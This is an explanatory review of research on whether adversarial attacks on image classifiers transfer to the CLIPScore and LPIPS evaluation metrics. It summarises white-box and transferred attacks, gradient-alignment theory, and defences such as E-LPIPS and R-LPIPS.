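# Can adversarial attacks on one vision model distort CLIPScore and LPIPS?

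## What the two metrics compute and how attacks transfer

Researchers use CLIPScore to measure how well an image fits a piece of text, and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) to measure how different two images look. Both metrics compute their scores automatically, using neural networks trained on many images. A small, deliberate change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make these networks' output very wrong. An image altered to cause errors in one network often causes errors in others. If a metric uses one of those other networks, it may give a misleading score to an image that looks ordinary.

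In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an image generator the instruction "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" and steered the generation so that an image classifier would not label the result as any kind of boat. A person should still see a canoe. Suppose someone checks this for several thousand such pictures by computing the CLIPScore between each one and the word "canoe", and this picture scores low. The score alone does not show whether the steering spoiled the canoe, which would make the low score correct, or the canoe is fine and the attack distorted the scoring network's output as well as the classifier's.

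Here, *transfer to the metric* means the second possibility, in which the score changes because the attack affects the metric's own network, not because the image shows something different. Hu and colleagues raise this concern, warning that using another deep model such as CLIP to check the content would limit the benchmark to images on which that model is robust. They do report one CLIP-based quality score, CLIP-IQA, which compares an image with prompts such as "good photo" and "bad photo".

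### CLIPScore

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an *embedding*. During training on 400 million images and captions from the web, the CLIP developers adjusted both networks so that the embeddings of a true image-caption pair point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took the trained model as it was and built a metric on it. For an image embedding **v** and a text embedding **c**, the score is

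$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}) = w \cdot \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0), \qquad w = 2.5$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The recommended recipe adds the prefix "A photo depicts" to the caption. If the canoe picture and the text "A photo depicts canoe" have a cosine of 0.30, the score is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. If an attack lowers the cosine to 0.24, the score falls to 0.60.

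This fall of 0.06 is larger than it looks. Hessel and colleagues found that cosines in practice run from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so it covers about 15 percent of the working range. The factor of 2.5 only stretches this range to something like 0 to 1 and leaves rankings unchanged. The score can formally reach 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, and values a little above 1 are possible. The stretching suits only one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. The software library pyiqa uses that version by default but lets the user swap in another CLIP model, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The choice of version matters even more for transfer, because it determines which network an attack would have to fool.

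A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. ViT-B/32 uses a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels on a side. Every layer then applies self-attention, which recomputes each patch's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the patches, with weights that depend on their content. This lets distant parts of the image influence one another from the first layer.

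Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions. On one collection of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with human opinion was 51.2 on a scale of 100, against 44.9 for SPICE, an older metric that needs several human-written captions for comparison. They also tested captions with one noun swapped for a wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and the true caption scored higher 87.2 percent of the time. This is good evidence that CLIPScore detects wrong captions, but it doesn't show how the metric scores tampered images, because the pictures in these tests were unaltered. In the canoe example, the caption is fixed and the picture may have been tampered with.

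### LPIPS

LPIPS starts from a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, and its grid of responses is called a *channel*. Later layers apply new filters to the channels of earlier layers, so their features cover larger areas and capture more complicated patterns.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, turned such features into a distance. Both images go through the same network. At each layer $l$ and each position $(h, w)$ the computation takes the channel responses, scales them to unit length, subtracts one image's from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

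$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. If, at a single position with two channels, one image has the normalised features (1, 0) and the other has (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (0.2, −0.6). With both weights at 1, the contribution is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. Lowering the second channel's weight to 0.5 reduces the contribution to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

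LPIPS usually takes its features from one of three networks, called *backbones*: AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. All three were first trained as classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To set the channel weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small reference patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to it. One variant of LPIPS keeps the network fixed and learns only the channel weights from these choices, which for VGG means 1,472 weights. Retraining the whole network on the human choices made agreement worse on the output of real image-processing algorithms. The fixed variant is therefore an ordinary image classifier without its final labelling stage, plus the learned channel weights. An attack that distorts the inner features of an AlexNet classifier also distorts the features that LPIPS with an AlexNet backbone uses to compute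 its distance.

People often name LPIPS and CLIPScore together, but they need different inputs. LPIPS is a *full-reference* metric: it compares an image with a second image, the reference, and without one there is nothing to compute. CLIPScore is *reference-free*, since it takes only the image and its text. (Hessel and colleagues use "reference" for a human-written caption, whereas in work on image quality it means a comparison image. CLIPScore needs neither.)

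A generated image of a canoe has no original to serve as the reference for LPIPS. Hu and colleagues therefore have the generator produce an *exemplar*, an unattacked image made alongside the adversarial one, and compute LPIPS between the two. If the exemplar shows a canoe, a small distance is an indirect sign that the adversarial image still does.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an image made or altered so that a model gives a wrong output while people still see the intended content. The standard method uses the model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model's output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. An attack uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the network fixed, whereas training changes the network to lower the loss.

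Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(y, x', w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label, $w$ now stands for the model's parameters, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the limit on how far the attack may move the image. The subscript $p$ fixes how one measures the distance. With $p = \infty$ the budget caps the change to any single pixel: if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, no pixel may move by more than 4 levels. With $p = 2$ it caps the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels together.

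The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole budget in one step. As *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) describes it, the attacker takes the sign of the gradient at every pixel, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever it exceeds the limit. The *attack success rate* is the share of images on which an attack causes the intended error.

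In a *white-box attack*, the attacker uses the gradients of the *target model*, the model the attack is meant to fool. Often the attacker can't access those gradients because someone else runs the model behind a web service. The attacker then crafts the image using the gradients of a *surrogate model* and tries it on the target. Success on a model other than the one used for crafting is called *adversarial transfer*. A metric can also be the target. In that case, the attacker uses the metric's score in place of the loss, and the attack succeeds if the score changes while the visible content does not.

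Hu and colleagues' images fit these definitions, but their attack can change an image visibly. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. The attack nudges the intermediate stages, and ε limits how far the steered process may drift from the unsteered one, so it isn't comparable to a pixel budget. Their own examples include a castle that has acquired fog and a jellyfish under altered lighting. A budget of a few levels per pixel nearly rules out the possibility that the attack spoiled the canoe, but a budget on the intermediate stages doesn't rule out such damage to a generated image. Fog could well make an image match its text less closely, so a low score on a generated image may reflect either an error in the metric or a worse match.

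### Why an attack on one network moves another

Networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar cues. Some are shapes and parts that people also use. Others, called *non-robust features*, are faint patterns that correlate with a label in the training images but that a slight change to the pixels can erase or reverse. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists these features among the proposed causes of transfer, along with similarity between the two models' gradients and the smoothness of the loss. If two networks both rely on a faint texture to recognise boats, an attack that removes the texture to fool one network also deprives the other of that cue.

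Demontis and colleagues make the argument exact for small perturbations. Write $\hat{\ell}$ for the surrogate's loss, ℓ for the target's, and $\hat{\delta}$ for the perturbation crafted on the surrogate. Near the original image the target's loss is roughly linear, so the attack changes it by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \hat{\delta}^{\top} \nabla_x \ell$$

that is, by the perturbation times the target's gradient. Under a straight-line budget the best perturbation for the surrogate is a step of length ε along the surrogate's own gradient. Putting that in gives

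$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attack has θ = 0 and gains the full $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$. A transferred attack gains the fraction cos θ of that, and the name for this fraction is *gradient alignment*. Suppose the target's gradient has length 4, the budget is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.2. The white-box attack then raises the loss by 2.0 and the transferred one by 0.4.

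An alignment of 0.2 is large for images because they have so many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. Even an alignment of 0.05 is about twenty times what chance would give. For the same reason, almost none of a random noise pattern points along any network's gradient, so it does much less harm than an attack of the same size.

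The experiments behind this account are small by current standards. For attacks on finished models, Demontis and colleagues used images of handwritten eights and nines and a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps. They tested linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks with two hidden layers. On the digits, they trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attack came closer to doing as much damage as the white-box attack. Attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better, because the loss of these surrogates varies less from one training set to the next. The damage also scales with the size of the target's gradient, so an attack has little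 effect on a target with small gradients, however well the gradients align.

Later work on image networks mostly supports the same conclusion. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) adjusts a surrogate so that its features resemble those of a second, "witness" network. This is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a correlation. On 100 ImageNet images, the two networks' features became more alike, and in the examples shown, attacks crafted on the adjusted surrogate transferred to the witness where attacks from the unadjusted one had failed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends heavily on which source and target are paired and is strongly associated with shared pretraining.

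However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers, and that the measured similarity of their sensitive regions was near zero. Transfer was strong only among classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images to teach a model to resist attacks. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will fool an unseen model. Gradient alignment explains why transfer can happen and which pairs of models favour it, but it does not establish that a particular image has fooled a particular scorer.

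### From classifiers to metrics

Demontis and colleagues compared classifiers that had the same labels to assign. A metric computes something else, so their result needs some care before it applies. For CLIPScore one can replace the target's loss with the score $s$, and the same linear step gives

$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x s\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the gradient of the surrogate's loss and the gradient of the score. The score falls if the cosine is negative, that is, if the pixel changes that make the classifier lose "boat" also turn CLIP's image embedding away from the text "canoe". Overlapping features make this plausible. Nothing in the formula guarantees it, and an attack could leave the score where it was or even raise it.

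LPIPS behaves differently when the reference is the unattacked version of the same image. An image's distance from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and the linear term vanishes. The distance then grows with the square of the perturbation, so doubling a small perturbation roughly quadruples the distance. Gradient alignment in the sense above no longer applies, and the distance depends on how strongly the backbone's features respond to the perturbation, in any direction. The linear argument applies again when the two images already differ before the attack, as when someone compares a blurred photograph with a sharp one and attacks the blurred one.

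The attacker's choice of surrogate matters in both cases. Hu and colleagues crafted attacks on convolutional networks (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) and on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), so their images can be used to compare surrogate architectures. Networks can also be related in ways other than architecture. The ViT-B/16 classifier shares the general design of the CLIP model inside CLIPScore but not its weights, while a convolutional CLIP has a different design but was trained on the same captions. The closest surrogate is CLIP ViT-B/32 itself, because CLIPScore uses its public weights unchanged. An attacker who chooses that model has the metric's gradients, so the attack on CLIPScore is white-box.

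## Direct attacks on CLIPScore and LPIPS

An attack aimed at a classifier can distort a metric only if small changes to an image can distort that metric at all. The simplest check is to attack the metric itself, which several groups have done for both CLIPScore and LPIPS. All but one of these attacks were white-box, so the results show roughly how large the errors can get for a given limit on the size of the change, but not how much of that error an attack crafted on another network would cause.

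CLIPScore and LPIPS can each be too favourable or too harsh. They are too favourable when an image that doesn't fit its text gets a high CLIPScore, or when two images that look different get a small LPIPS distance. They are too harsh when an image that fits its text gets a low CLIPScore, or when two near-identical images get a large LPIPS distance. For the canoe picture, the harsh error matters more, because an attack that hides the canoe from a classifier would most plausibly lower the CLIPScore too. However, much of the work on CLIPScore concerns the favourable error, because it is aimed at image search, where an attacker wants an image to rank high.

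### Raising and lowering CLIPScore within a small budget

In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) tested whether attacks could both lower and raise scores from CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIPScore's default model. They used images from TEdBench, a benchmark for systems that edit a photograph to match a text, and scored three kinds of input against the text: edits by Imagic, a strong editing system; the unedited photographs; and pure noise. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255, or two brightness levels. It lowered the scores of the good edits and raised those of the unedited photographs and the noise. The table gives the average cosines. CLIP-JEM is a version of the same network that they trained further to resist such attacks.

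| Input | CLIP, no attack | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM, no attack | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edits | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

CLIP ranks the three inputs correctly without an attack, but ranks the good edits last after one. Their average score, multiplied by 2.5, falls from 0.76 to 0.51, the score of plain noise before the attack. The attacked noise scores as high as the good edits did before it. A change of two brightness levels is very hard to see, so a change in what the pictures show can't explain these shifts.

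An attack can lower a score as easily as it can raise one. It reduces the cosine similarity of the good edits by 0.098, about a quarter of the working range that Hessel and colleagues found. Before the attack, the good edits scored only 0.029 higher than the unedited photographs, so an attack on the edits alone would reverse the order with a third of this effect. This matters for attacks transferred from another model, which usually keep only a fraction of their effect.

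CLIP-JEM's training addressed each direction separately. Ganz and Elad kept the text network fixed and trained the image network for 20,000 steps on captioned web images. One part used attacked versions of matching images and taught the network to keep scoring them high. The other part generated images by following the network's gradients towards a high score, then taught the network to score them low. After this training, the attack moves the averages by less than 0.007 and the ranking stays the same. But the good edits' lead over the unedited photographs shrinks from 0.0205 to 0.0085, so the order may well flip for some individual pictures. Ganz and Elad don't report how many images they used or how many steps the attack took, and a stronger attack might have a larger effect.

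Random noise can also raise CLIP's scores without an attack. When Ganz and Elad mixed random noise into the Imagic edits, ordinary CLIP's scores rose with the noise up to a mixing weight of 0.45, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased. A test of whether an attack transfers to the metric therefore needs a comparison with random noise of the same size. Otherwise, researchers may mistake CLIP's ordinary response to a degraded picture for the effect of the attack.

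How much an attack can lower CLIPScore also depends on the wording of the text. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) examined attacks that lower an image's score for a single template, such as "A photo of a" followed by the label. These attacks often failed to lower the image's similarity to more detailed descriptions of the same thing. An attack that lowers the canoe picture's score for "A photo depicts canoe" could therefore barely change its score for a sentence about a narrow wooden boat on a lake, even if the attacker has full access to CLIP's gradients.

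### Images that outscore genuine matches

The favourable error can be much larger when the attacker may change the image freely. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that scores high for many unrelated texts. Their attack raised the image's lowest score across all the texts, so matching a few of them very well was not enough.

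The first experiment used the titles and painters of ten famous artworks and a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. Each real painting had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 with its own title. An image that started as random pixels and still looked much like noise reached 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles. Another attack started from an ordinary picture and could change each pixel by up to 15 levels. The resulting picture reached 0.45 to 0.49 and remained recognisable, with some visible artefacts.

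A third attack used no gradients. An evolutionary search generated short codes, a ready-made decoder turned them into images, and CLIP's scores for those images guided the next round. The resulting images scored 0.32 to 0.38, which matches or slightly exceeds the real paintings. The search took 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each, or more than half a million images in total. Keeping a scorer's weights secret therefore doesn't protect it from someone who can submit images and see their scores, although it makes the attack slower and weaker.

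Freiberger and colleagues then crafted images that each targeted the same 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The image that started from random pixels outscored all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs of those classes (99.92 percent). The altered ordinary picture outscored 99.76 percent and the gradient-free image 97.92 percent. On the 975 classes that the attack had not targeted, the images still outscored between 74 and 89 percent of the photographs on average. In another test, with words for kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle and musical instrument, an image crafted for half of the words in a group scored nearly as well on most of the other half.

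The proposed explanation is that even genuine matches have low cosines, which leaves room for other images to score higher. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even a well-matched image and text point in quite different directions. Researchers call this separation between image and text embeddings the *modality gap*. If ordinary photographs can't get much closer to a text than this, an image unlike any photograph may still be able to.

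Freiberger and colleagues tested this idea by moving the two sets of embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the difference between their averages. They chose the size of the shift to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The existing attack images then outscored only 1 to 3 percent of the photographs. This drop alone is weak evidence, because any change to a scorer may spoil an image tuned to the old version. New images that they crafted for the shifted model still outscored 63.2 percent of the photographs in the strongest case and 38.6 percent in the weakest. The modality gap seems to explain part of the problem, but an attacker who knows about the correction can recover much of the effect.

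The mathematics of a later attack helps explain how one image can suit so many texts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, raised the average score across the texts where Freiberger and colleagues had raised the lowest. Write $\hat{g}$ for the image embedding scaled to length 1 and $\hat{f}_1, \dots, \hat{f}_N$ for the text embeddings scaled the same way. The average cosine is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{g}^{\top}\hat{f}_i = \hat{g}^{\top}\bar{f}, \qquad \bar{f} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{f}_i$$

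The attack only has to turn the image embedding towards the average text embedding $\bar{f}$, and the highest average cosine it could reach with the texts is the length of $\bar{f}$. If ten texts all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, that length is $\sqrt{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.74, far above the cosine of 0.3 that a painting has with its own title.

Chen and colleagues used the same ten artwork titles and added two terms to the objective, one to even out the scores across texts and one to keep pixel values within a set range. With the range they recommend, the average cosine was nearly 0.66, and the highest single score was 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". They report average gains of 42.7 percent on the artwork titles and 27.3 percent on ImageNet classes. The baseline for these percentages is unclear, since a rise from about 0.3 to 0.66 would be a gain of more than 100 percent.

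*FoCLIP* also claims that the images keep high visual quality, but the evidence for this is thin. It sets no limit on how far an image may move from the starting picture and doesn't report how far the images moved. It restricts pixel values to a range, which rules out extreme values but still allows the attack to change what the picture shows. When the researchers compared possible ranges, the clearest image had an average CLIP score of only 0.32, about the same as a genuine painting. They judged by eye that the image with an average of 0.66 was almost as clear. *FoCLIP* is good evidence that CLIP's scores can go far above those of genuine matches, but weaker evidence that they can do so while the picture stays the same. Ganz and Elad's experiment is more convincing on that point because it allowed only small changes to the image.

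Inflating an image's score for many texts seems to require a fairly large change to the image. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results when they limited the change to 10 brightness levels or fewer, whereas Ganz and Elad needed only 2 to inflate the score for one text per image. The larger change also greatly altered CLIP's embedding of the ordinary picture. Its cosine similarity to the original embedding was only 0.29, although a person would see the same picture with some artefacts.

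Freiberger and colleagues also crafted attack images for a CLIP model with a convolutional image network and for two newer models of the same general kind, BLIP and SigLIP. The attack images clearly outscored real photographs on BLIP and SigLIP and roughly matched them on the convolutional CLIP. These results suggest that many scorers are vulnerable to such attacks. However, each attack used the gradients of the model under test, so the results don't show that an image crafted for one model would get an inflated score from another.

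### Detecting an inflated score

Chen and colleagues noticed that their altered images lost an average of 63.2 percent of their score when converted to greyscale, against 8.5 percent for the original photographs. They used this difference to build a detector that flags an image if its score is high in colour and drops sharply in greyscale. The detector reached 91 percent accuracy on 50 photographs from each of 25 ImageNet classes, plus an altered version of each photograph. They tuned its thresholds on score distributions from these images, so it may be less accurate on new ones. They doubt that the method would work against every attack, especially one that changes the score only slightly.

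They suspect that CLIP relies heavily on colour. Such images may instead depend on an exact pattern of pixels, which almost any processing disturbs, and this broader explanation would fit equally well. Freiberger and colleagues found that blurring any one region of their artwork images lowered the cosine similarity by 0.1 to 0.2, while blurring real paintings had a milder effect that depended on the region.

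Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the visible artefacts their attack leaves, and it classified 99.01 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. The altered images used for training and testing all came from the same attack, aimed at the same 25 classes, which is the most favourable case for a detector. They also retrained CLIP to assign such images to a special label. The retrained model gave low scores to the old attack images, but a newly crafted one scored as high as real photographs.

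These detectors would be of limited use for the canoe picture. The greyscale test applies only to images with a high score, so it can't flag a good image whose score an attack has lowered. The artefact detector might respond to a different attack, but Freiberger and colleagues tested it only on their own attack.

### LPIPS in both directions

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) produced both kinds of error in LPIPS on 30 photographs from OpenImages. For the favourable error, they paired each photograph with an unrelated target picture and made a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. The attack then changed the photograph's pixels to match the target as closely as possible without exceeding the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original. The attacked images looked wildly different from the originals. With the VGG backbone, they were on average 16.2 times as far from the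 originals as the noisy copies were, measured as straight-line distance over all pixels. With SqueezeNet the ratio was 15.2.

For the harsh error, they reversed the roles, capping the pixel distance at a small value and raising LPIPS as far as possible. With VGG, the LPIPS distance between a photograph and an altered version that looked almost the same was 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the set. With SqueezeNet, it was 1.74 times the average.

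Both errors have a common source in how unevenly LPIPS responds to change. Near an image $x_0$ the distance has no linear term, so for a small perturbation $v$ it is approximately

$$d(x_0, x_0 + v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the distance around $x_0$. Its eigenvalues give the response along particular directions in pixel space. Random noise gets the average response. Kettunen and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues on ten images and found that the steepest direction had about 4,540 times the average. The flattest, which they had to estimate on smaller images, had about 0.0000055 times the average. An attack can thus raise LPIPS with very little change to the pixels by moving along steep directions, or change the pixels a great deal at almost no cost in LPIPS by moving along flat ones.

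These figures also indicate that an attack on another model would need only slight alignment with the steepest direction of LPIPS to change the score more than random noise does. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 to that direction would produce about 11 times the response to random noise (0.05² × 4,540) from that direction alone. This calculation holds only for small perturbations, and it doesn't show whether an attack on a classifier aligns even that closely with the steepest direction.

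In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) repeated the harsh attack on a larger set of images with the AlexNet backbone. They used the validation photographs of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and changed each pixel by up to 0.05 of the brightness range, about 13 levels out of 255. Nearly every attacked photograph ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its original. Earlier work on perceptual attacks had taken 0.5 as the point beyond which people notice a difference. A change of 13 levels can be faintly visible on smooth areas, so the attacked photographs are better described as near-identical to the originals than as identical.

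The damage looked milder in Zhang and colleagues' test, which compares LPIPS with people's choices between two patches. When an attack changed one of the patches by up to 8 levels, agreement with the human choices fell from 83.5 to 68.4 percent for distortions made by neural networks. For the output of deblurring software, it fell from 60.9 to 51.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. An attack on this test has to overcome the existing difference between the two patches, which may be why LPIPS still ranked many pairs the same way.

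Metrics built on vision transformers seem no safer. *LipSim* (2023) tested CLIP as a full-reference metric, comparing the embeddings of two images with no text. On NIGHT, a collection of human similarity judgments, CLIP's agreement with people fell from 93.9 percent to 0.9 percent under the mildest attack. DreamSim, which combines CLIP with two other transformers, fell from 96.2 to 2.2 percent. Agreement this far below 50 percent means the attack reversed almost all of the metrics' choices. *R-LPIPS* used different images, attacks and budgets, so these figures can't show that transformers are more vulnerable than AlexNet.

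### Making LPIPS harder to attack

Kettunen and colleagues' defence, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random versions of the two images, each time applying the same random shift, flip, colour change and downscaling to both. A perturbation has to work for nearly all of these versions to move the average. E-LPIPS also uses features from every layer, replaces a type of operation that ignores some features, and randomly switches off a small share of the features.

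The defence weakened both attacks, even though they took its random changes into account. The favourable attack had moved a photograph 16.3 times as far as the noisy copy. This ratio fell to 14.5 with the extra layers and the replaced operation, then to 10.8 with shifts and flips, 6.3 with colour changes, 4.6 with changes of size and 3.0 with the random switching-off. The harsh attack reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, down from 3.12. That is still a large distance for two images with such similar pixel values, although the changes were easier to see than in the attacks on ordinary LPIPS. The defended metric agreed with human choices 69.2 percent of the time, which is between the scores of the two ordinary versions.

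The same type of defence had already failed for classifiers, which Ghazanfari and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt this one. Kettunen and colleagues had already argued that the cases differ, because an attack can fool a classifier by changing only its final output but has to change features throughout the network to control LPIPS. They present this as a likely explanation and offer no guarantee against stronger attacks.

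R-LPIPS uses adversarial training. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained the channel weights on attacked patches and left the AlexNet backbone unchanged. The features therefore remain as easy to distort as before, and any protection has to come from giving less weight to the channels that an attack changes most. For distortions made by neural networks, agreement with people under the 8-level attack rose from 68.4 to 74.8 percent, while agreement on unattacked images fell by half a point. For the output of colourisation software, however, agreement fell from 58.7 to 58.0 percent when the attack altered the first of the two patches.

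Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that R-LPIPS distances stay far below 0.5 under the 13-level attack, even when the attack targets R-LPIPS itself. This is less informative than it sounds, because the 0.5 threshold comes from ordinary LPIPS, and training that changes the weights can shrink all distances, including those between images that really differ. They also attacked classifiers with images kept within a distance of 0.5 from the original, measured by either LPIPS or R-LPIPS. One defended classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8 percent under the LPIPS limit and to 0.2 percent under the R-LPIPS limit. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but a limit of 0.5 may simply allow a larger change on the R-LPIPS scale. The human-choice test avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two distances is smaller. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust)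 Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that metrics based on adversarially trained CLIP encoders have since outperformed R-LPIPS.

*R-LPIPS* also includes one small test of transfer between metrics. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered photographs to raise ordinary LPIPS, then measured them with R-LPIPS. The R-LPIPS distances were very small, and smaller than when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly. Both metrics use the same AlexNet features and differ only in their channel weights, so a shared backbone was not enough for the attack to transfer in full. The difference in scale between the metrics may explain some of this. R-LPIPS is also unusually hard to attack because it was trained to resist this kind of image, whereas Ghildyal and Liu tested transfer to metrics without such protection.

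## Attacks made on one model and scored by another

The attack on the canoe picture used a classifier's gradients, not those of CLIPScore or LPIPS, so it can distort these metrics only if part of its effect transfers to a different network. Researchers have tested whether attacks transfer from LPIPS to other distance metrics, from one quality metric to another, and from ImageNet classifiers to CLIP. Some of the effect transferred in each case, but usually much less than a white-box attack achieves, and the amount varied widely between pairs of models.

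### From LPIPS to other distance metrics

Ghildyal and Liu reused data from Zhang and colleagues, in which people chose which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. They kept the 12,227 items on which all five people agreed. The attack alters the closer version until the metric rates the other one as closer. This flip is an error if the change is too slight to see. Counting flips also avoids comparing changes in distance across metrics, since a 10 percent change in one metric's distance doesn't mean the same as a 10 percent change in another's.

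The source model was LPIPS with the AlexNet backbone. The main attack was spatial: it moves pixels by tiny distances, which warps the image slightly, and searches for the displacements that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 50\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}} + s_{\text{adv}}}\right)^2 + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

Here $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the LPIPS distance from the reference to the attacked image, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the other, unattacked image. If these are 0.20 and 0.30, the fraction is 0.60. If the attack raises $s_{\text{adv}}$ to 0.35, the fraction drops to 0.46, and any value below 0.5 means the ranking has flipped. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels for moving in different directions, which keeps the warp smooth.

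The spatial attack flipped 4,658 of the 11,303 judgments that LPIPS had originally got right. Ghildyal and Liu discarded the items with larger or visible changes and scored the remaining 2,726 with other metrics. They also tried PGD on the same items, alone and on top of the spatial attack. Twenty PGD steps could change a pixel by at most 2.6 brightness levels. The table shows the percentage of each metric's correct judgments that flipped. The last column comes from a separate test on patches of 256 by 256 pixels, while the others used 64 by 64.

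| Metric | Spatial | PGD, 20 steps | Spatial and PGD | PGD, larger patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG backbone | 6 | 35 | 43 | 11.4 |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet backbone | 5 | 26 | 35 | 4.3 |
| E-LPIPS | 21 | 26 | 33 | 1.4 |
| DISTS (texture and structure) | 6 | 24 | 33 | 4.0 |
| PIM-5 (trained on video frames) | 31 | 34 | 39 | 6.0 |
| SwinIQA (transformer) | 11 | 15 | 21 | 2.8 |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet backbone | 4 | 8 | 13 | 2.3 |
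| SSIM (no neural network) | 4 | 21 | 26 | 3.7 |
| Plain pixel distance | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.4 |

The combined attack flipped LPIPS with the VGG backbone on 43 percent of items, more than any other metric. Plain pixel distance gives a rough baseline, because it has no learned features for the attack to exploit. It flipped on 12 percent, so some flips probably occur because the attack altered one of two close candidates. All these rates are likely to be high, because LPIPS had already flipped on the 2,726 items, and many of them were probably close decisions for related metrics too.

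ST-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu redesigned to tolerate small shifts. Its AlexNet version has the same basic design as the source model, yet the combined attack flipped only 13 percent of its judgments. But ST-LPIPS is almost as easy to attack directly as ordinary LPIPS. On another set of images, white-box PGD flipped 82 percent of its correct judgments, compared with 85 percent for ordinary LPIPS.

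The spatial attack flipped E-LPIPS and PIM-5 far more often than it flipped the other metrics in the table, and adding PGD made fairly little difference. Both metrics use random sampling to compute a score, so chance may account for some of the flips on close pairs. They may also respond more strongly to warping than the others do.

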